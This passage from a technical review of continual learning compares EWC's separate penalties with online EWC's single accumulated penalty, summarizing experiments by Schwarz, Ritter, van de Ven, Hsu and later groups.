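*Progress & Compress* (2018), by Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, appeared within months of the reply and introduced online EWC, a variant that uses a single penalty. Three of its authors, Agnieszka Grabska-Barwinska, Razvan Pascanu and Raia Hadsell, had also co-written the original EWC paper.

### Online EWC and its fading factor

Progress & Compress trains two networks. The first learns each new task without a penalty. The second then learns to reproduce the first network's outputs, while an EWC penalty protects what it has retained from earlier tasks. With one penalty per task, this second step would need more resources with every task. Schwarz and colleagues saw two ways to keep the requirement constant: merge the original penalties into one quadratic, which leaves training unchanged, or apply the Laplace approximation to the whole posterior. They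 chose the second, which they credited to Huszár.

After task $i$, online EWC updates a running total of Fisher values, and the network then trains on the next task with a penalty built from that total:

$$F^*_i = \gamma F^*_{i-1} + F_i, \qquad L_{i+1}(\theta) + \sum_k \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\gamma F^*_{i,k}\,(\theta_k - \theta^*_{i,k})^2.$$

Here $k$ runs over the weights, $\theta^*_i$ are the weights at the end of task $i$, and $\gamma$ is a fading factor, usually a little below 1. Ignoring the prior, this is Huszár's penalty when $\gamma = 1$.

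Schwarz and colleagues added $\gamma$ to handle tasks that recur. Huszár avoided counting the data from such tasks twice by keeping a separate term for each task, but storage then grows with the number of tasks. Online EWC instead keeps one running total and shrinks it slightly, multiplying it by $\gamma$, before adding each new term. For a fixed set of $N$ equally important tasks, $\gamma = 1 - 1/N$ would remove one task's average share at each step, and the total would settle at $N$ tasks' worth. The method therefore has to detect when the task changes, but it doesn't have to identify the task.

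On a first pass through the tasks, there is no contribution from an earlier visit to remove, so $\gamma$ only makes the network forget. Schwarz and colleagues considered this useful too, because a network of fixed size eventually has to forget some of what it has learned to make room for new tasks.

Online EWC still departs from Bayes' rule, under which the old posterior becomes the new prior at full strength. Multiplying the Fisher values by $\gamma$ flattens that posterior, as if every earlier task had supplied only a fraction $\gamma$ of its data. The discount compounds, so a task learned $k$ tasks ago keeps $\gamma^k$ of its original influence. In the one-weight example with 50 tasks and $\gamma = 0.95$, the latest task has 5.4% of the influence and the first has 0.4%, where joint training would give each 2%. Online EWC therefore favors recent tasks, whereas the separate penalties of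 the original form favor the earliest and would give the first task 50% in this example.

Schwarz and colleagues also rescaled each task's Fisher values to a common size, because a more deterministic policy produces larger values and they wanted to protect all tasks equally. Under Bayes' rule, however, a task whose data constrain the weights more tightly should count for more.

### Online Laplace

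Another group kept Huszár's recursion and dropped the diagonal approximation. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, started from the same statistical tradition as Huszár, in particular Opper and Winther's work on online learning. They cited his letter for a similar recursion and for the warning that EWC may overcount early tasks. Their penalty after task $t$ is

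$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*_t)^\top \Lambda_t\,(\theta - \theta^*_t), \qquad \Lambda_t = \Lambda_{t-1} + \lambda H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the curvature of task $t$'s loss at $\theta^*_t$. Here $\Lambda_t$ is a matrix, so it can register that raising one weight is harmless if another falls.

Because the full matrix would be far too large, Ritter and colleagues treated the layers as independent and approximated each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the curvature with respect to its outputs. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its block has 100 million entries, while the two small matrices have 20,000 in total.

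They tested the method on 50 shuffled versions of MNIST in a row, with a deliberately small network of two 100-unit layers. Average accuracy stayed above 90% across all 50 tasks, close to that of a network trained on all the tasks jointly. The single penalty did better than separate penalties throughout, especially with diagonal curvature. Switching from diagonal to Kronecker-factored curvature made a bigger difference than changing the anchors.

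The same holds for their second test, a sequence of five image datasets: MNIST, notMNIST (letters in various fonts), Fashion MNIST (clothing), SVHN (street numbers) and CIFAR-10 (natural images). The better curvature estimate raised average accuracy from 82.7% to 85.4% with the single penalty and from 83.0% to 85.3% with separate penalties. So it helped the original form, with separate penalties, almost as much, even though that form departs from Bayes' rule after the second task.

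These gains are some evidence that a closer approximation to the posterior reduces forgetting. The results for different penalty strengths also support this. If the approximation were accurate, the best strength, $\lambda$, should be 1. On shuffled MNIST the best value was 3, and at 1 the network forgot the first task, which suggests that the approximate posterior was too wide. With diagonal curvature, none of the strengths Ritter and colleagues tried gave a good balance between the first task and the latest.

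They also tested the effect of using old Fisher values after the weights have moved, an approximation that both forms of EWC share. Between tasks, they used all the old data to recompute every task's curvature at the latest weights. On shuffled MNIST this made no significant difference, and on the five image datasets it changed the average by less than 0.2 points. Out-of-date curvature was therefore not the main problem in these experiments. But the recomputed values are still local, so the test does not address the EWC authors' worry that the loss rises faster farther away.

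### Two other routes to a single penalty

Synaptic Intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced in 2017, used a single running penalty before Huszár wrote his note. *Three scenarios for continual learning* describes it as one quadratic penalty anchored at the latest weights, with each weight's importance added up over all past tasks. The method measures importance during training rather than afterwards. For each weight, it tracks how much of the fall in the loss came from that weight's movements, then divides this by the square of the distance the weight moved, plus a small constant in case the weight barely moved.

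This measure of importance is related to curvature. If a single weight moves a distance $d$ to the bottom of a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, the loss falls by $hd^2/2$, and dividing by $d^2$ leaves $h/2$. Multiplying $h/2$ by the squared distance from the anchor reproduces the original loss. In a deep network the match is much rougher, since the weights move together and the path is noisy.

*Generalized Variational Continual Learning* reaches online EWC from a different approximation to Bayes' rule. Variational continual learning fits a Gaussian to the posterior by rewarding it for predicting the new data and penalizing it for straying from the previous Gaussian. The generalized version multiplies the second part by a number $\beta$. If $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the fitted Gaussian after task $t$, the best fit satisfies

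$$\Sigma_t^{-1} = \Sigma_{t-1}^{-1} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[H_t],$$

where the average is over weights drawn from that Gaussian. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the Gaussian shrinks to a point and the average becomes the curvature at that point. The penalty on moving its center is $\beta/2$ times the squared distance, weighted by $\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}$. The two factors of $\beta$ cancel, which leaves a single penalty with the accumulated curvature of all past tasks.

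A larger $\beta$ averages the curvature over a wider region, which is one way to address the EWC authors' complaint that the Fisher information is too local. The derivation gives no fading factor, and *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* reports that adding one did not improve performance.

### Separate and single penalties compared

Several groups have run both forms on the same tasks. Schwarz and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and treated each of 50 alphabets as a task. They trained to convergence on each alphabet, went through the set up to five times and repeated this for five random orders. For both forms, they chose $\lambda$ from seven values by accuracy after the fifth pass. For online EWC, they also chose $\gamma$ from five values, which gave it more chances to do well.

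In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias compared the forms of the penalty on split MNIST (five tasks of two digits each) and on ten shuffled versions of MNIST, with 20 runs per result. They chose the settings by test accuracy. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) independently ran nearly the same experiments in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, with a grid search and ten runs. Both groups tested three scenarios. In the first, the network is told which task an example belongs to. In the second, it isn't told but can answer without that information. In the third, it has to choose among the classes of all tasks.

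| Average accuracy after the last task (%) | Separate penalties | Single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and colleagues: Omniglot, one pass | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Omniglot, five passes | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| Ritter and colleagues: five image datasets, diagonal | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| Five image datasets, Kronecker-factored | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| *Three scenarios for continual learning*: split MNIST, task known | 98.6 | 99.1 |
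| Split MNIST, task unknown | 64.0 | 64.3 |
| Shuffled MNIST, task known | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| Shuffled MNIST, task unknown | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| Shuffled MNIST, all classes at once | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| Hsu and colleagues: split MNIST, task known | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| Split MNIST, task unknown | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| Shuffled MNIST, task known | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Shuffled MNIST, task unknown | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Shuffled MNIST, all classes at once | 26.3 | 42.6 |
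| The same, with all outputs present from the start | 92.0 | 86.6 |

The single penalty is ahead in 11 of the 15 rows, but neither form wins consistently. The gap is never more than about 1.5 points, except on Omniglot and in the rows with all classes at once. On shuffled MNIST with the task known, the two groups used the same network size, optimizer and learning rate, and about ten passes through the data. The single penalty was 1.2 points ahead in one study and 0.2 behind in the other. The 1.2-point lead disappeared when van de Ven and Tolias gave the network the task's identity in its hidden layers instead of at the output, with both forms scoring 96.9%.

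The largest gaps occur when the network must choose among all 100 classes, ten for each shuffle. Joint training reaches about 98% there, so 34% or 43% is still a failure. Which form scores higher also depends on when the outputs enter training. When Hsu and colleagues added outputs only as new classes arrived, the single penalty led by 16 points. When all 100 outputs were trained from the first task, both forms did far better and separate penalties led by 5 points. On split MNIST with all classes at once, both forms scored about 20%, no better than a network with no protection against forgetting.

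Tuning can matter far more than the choice of anchor. In an earlier version of their study, *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2018) found that neither form helped on split MNIST with the task known. Both scored about 85%, the same as ordinary training. They later realized that $\lambda$ had been much too small, because telling two digits apart is so easy that the Fisher values after training are tiny. With $\lambda$ several orders of magnitude larger than usual, both forms rose to about 99%. Hsu and colleagues saw a similar effect on a sequence of 78 two-class tasks. Online EWC averaged 82% with the best $\lambda$ they tried and 61% with the worst, against 58% for a network with no penalty.

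### Early and late tasks

Huszár predicted that separate penalties would favor the earliest tasks, an effect that averages over all tasks can hide. Ritter and colleagues reported results for each of their five image datasets. With diagonal curvature, separate penalties did better on the first three datasets, by 1.0 to 1.4 points, and worse on the last two, with the largest deficit, 2.0 points, on SVHN, the fourth. In the one-weight example, the task just before the latest one also loses the most, but only the first of five tasks would gain. With Kronecker-factored curvature, the pattern mostly disappeared. The datasets came in a single order, so it is hard to separate the effect of a dataset's position from that of its difficulty.

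If separate penalties make the outcome depend on the order of the tasks, scores should vary more between orders with separate penalties than with online EWC. The Omniglot results are a second hint of this, though five orders are too few to be sure. After the first pass, the standard deviation across the orders was 4.7 points with separate penalties and 3.2 with online EWC, and scores varied less with online EWC after four of the five passes.

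Schwarz and colleagues had expected online EWC to remember older tasks less well, because no penalty holds the weights near their old values. On Omniglot, using the same $\lambda$ for both forms of EWC, they found no significant difference in how well the two retained the first alphabet while the network learned the other 49.

They did find the expected loss in a small experiment on shuffled MNIST, designed to imitate hard problems on which training stops too soon. The network had two hidden layers of 30 units and learned five shuffles in turn. After 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, separate penalties gave higher accuracy than online EWC on every task. With 500 steps, the network saw only 16,000 images per task, about a quarter of one pass through the data. After 10,000 steps per task, separate penalties retained the most recent tasks less well than after 500 steps, while online EWC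 still had trouble with the older ones.

This supports the EWC authors' argument that the original form can work better when training has not converged. But Schwarz and colleagues deliberately did not tune the settings, so the experiment cannot show whether online EWC needed different anchors or just a stronger penalty.

Protecting old tasks also made new ones harder to learn, whichever anchor was used. Schwarz and colleagues trained agents on a series of Atari games. After learning one to five games, an agent with separate penalties reached only 50% to 55% of a dedicated network's score on a new game, and an agent with online EWC reached 49% to 57%.

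### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The label "EWC" no longer shows which penalty a researcher used. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) describes online EWC as the "more mathematically sound variant" but lists it in its tables simply as EWC. Van de Ven also uses the label for the online version described by Huszár, as he explains in a footnote in his 2025 study of the Fisher information.

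His results also show that other details can easily obscure a comparison of the two forms. On split CIFAR-10, a harder sequence than split MNIST, EWC reached 84.9% with exactly computed Fisher values and 83.4% with a common shortcut that sums the gradients of a batch of examples before squaring them, so that gradients of opposite sign cancel. That gap is as large as most in the table above. Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular libraries for continual learning, use the shortcut.

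Liu and Chang built their 2026 experiments on PyCIL. They report that online EWC beat EWC in all 18 of their image-classification settings, often by a wide margin. On CIFAR-100, with 50 classes first and then five groups of ten, final accuracy was 29.7% for online EWC and 14.6% for EWC. They attribute this advantage to the way online EWC accumulates importance over tasks. Their formula for EWC already has one penalty anchored at the latest weights, and they do not describe the baseline as keeping separate penalties. The comparison may therefore test the effect of adding up the Fisher values, which both sides of the 2018 exchange did, rather than the effect of using a single penalty.

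They also tested Logits Reversal, their own way of estimating each weight's importance, on a model that handles both images and text. The model learned four tasks in sequence, including answering questions about pictures. After the last task, average accuracy was 52.6% with Logits Reversal and 43.0% with the usual Fisher values.

Researchers have also applied the accumulated penalty to low-rank adapters, which fine-tune large pre-trained models by keeping the original weights fixed and learning a change to them, written as the product of two small matrices $A$ and $B$. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including van de Ven, use one shared adapter for all tasks, whereas earlier methods gave each task its own. They penalize the entries of $AB$ according to the accumulated Fisher values of past tasks. The penalty is zero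 when $AB$ is zero, so it matches Huszár's form if each task's change is merged into the model before the next task begins.

The disagreement between Huszár and the EWC authors does not affect many applications, because both forms give the same penalty when there is only one earlier stage to preserve. This is the case when a developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model once and wants to protect only what it could do before. Ritter and colleagues note that the two forms are also the same in one of their own experiments, in which a network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9.
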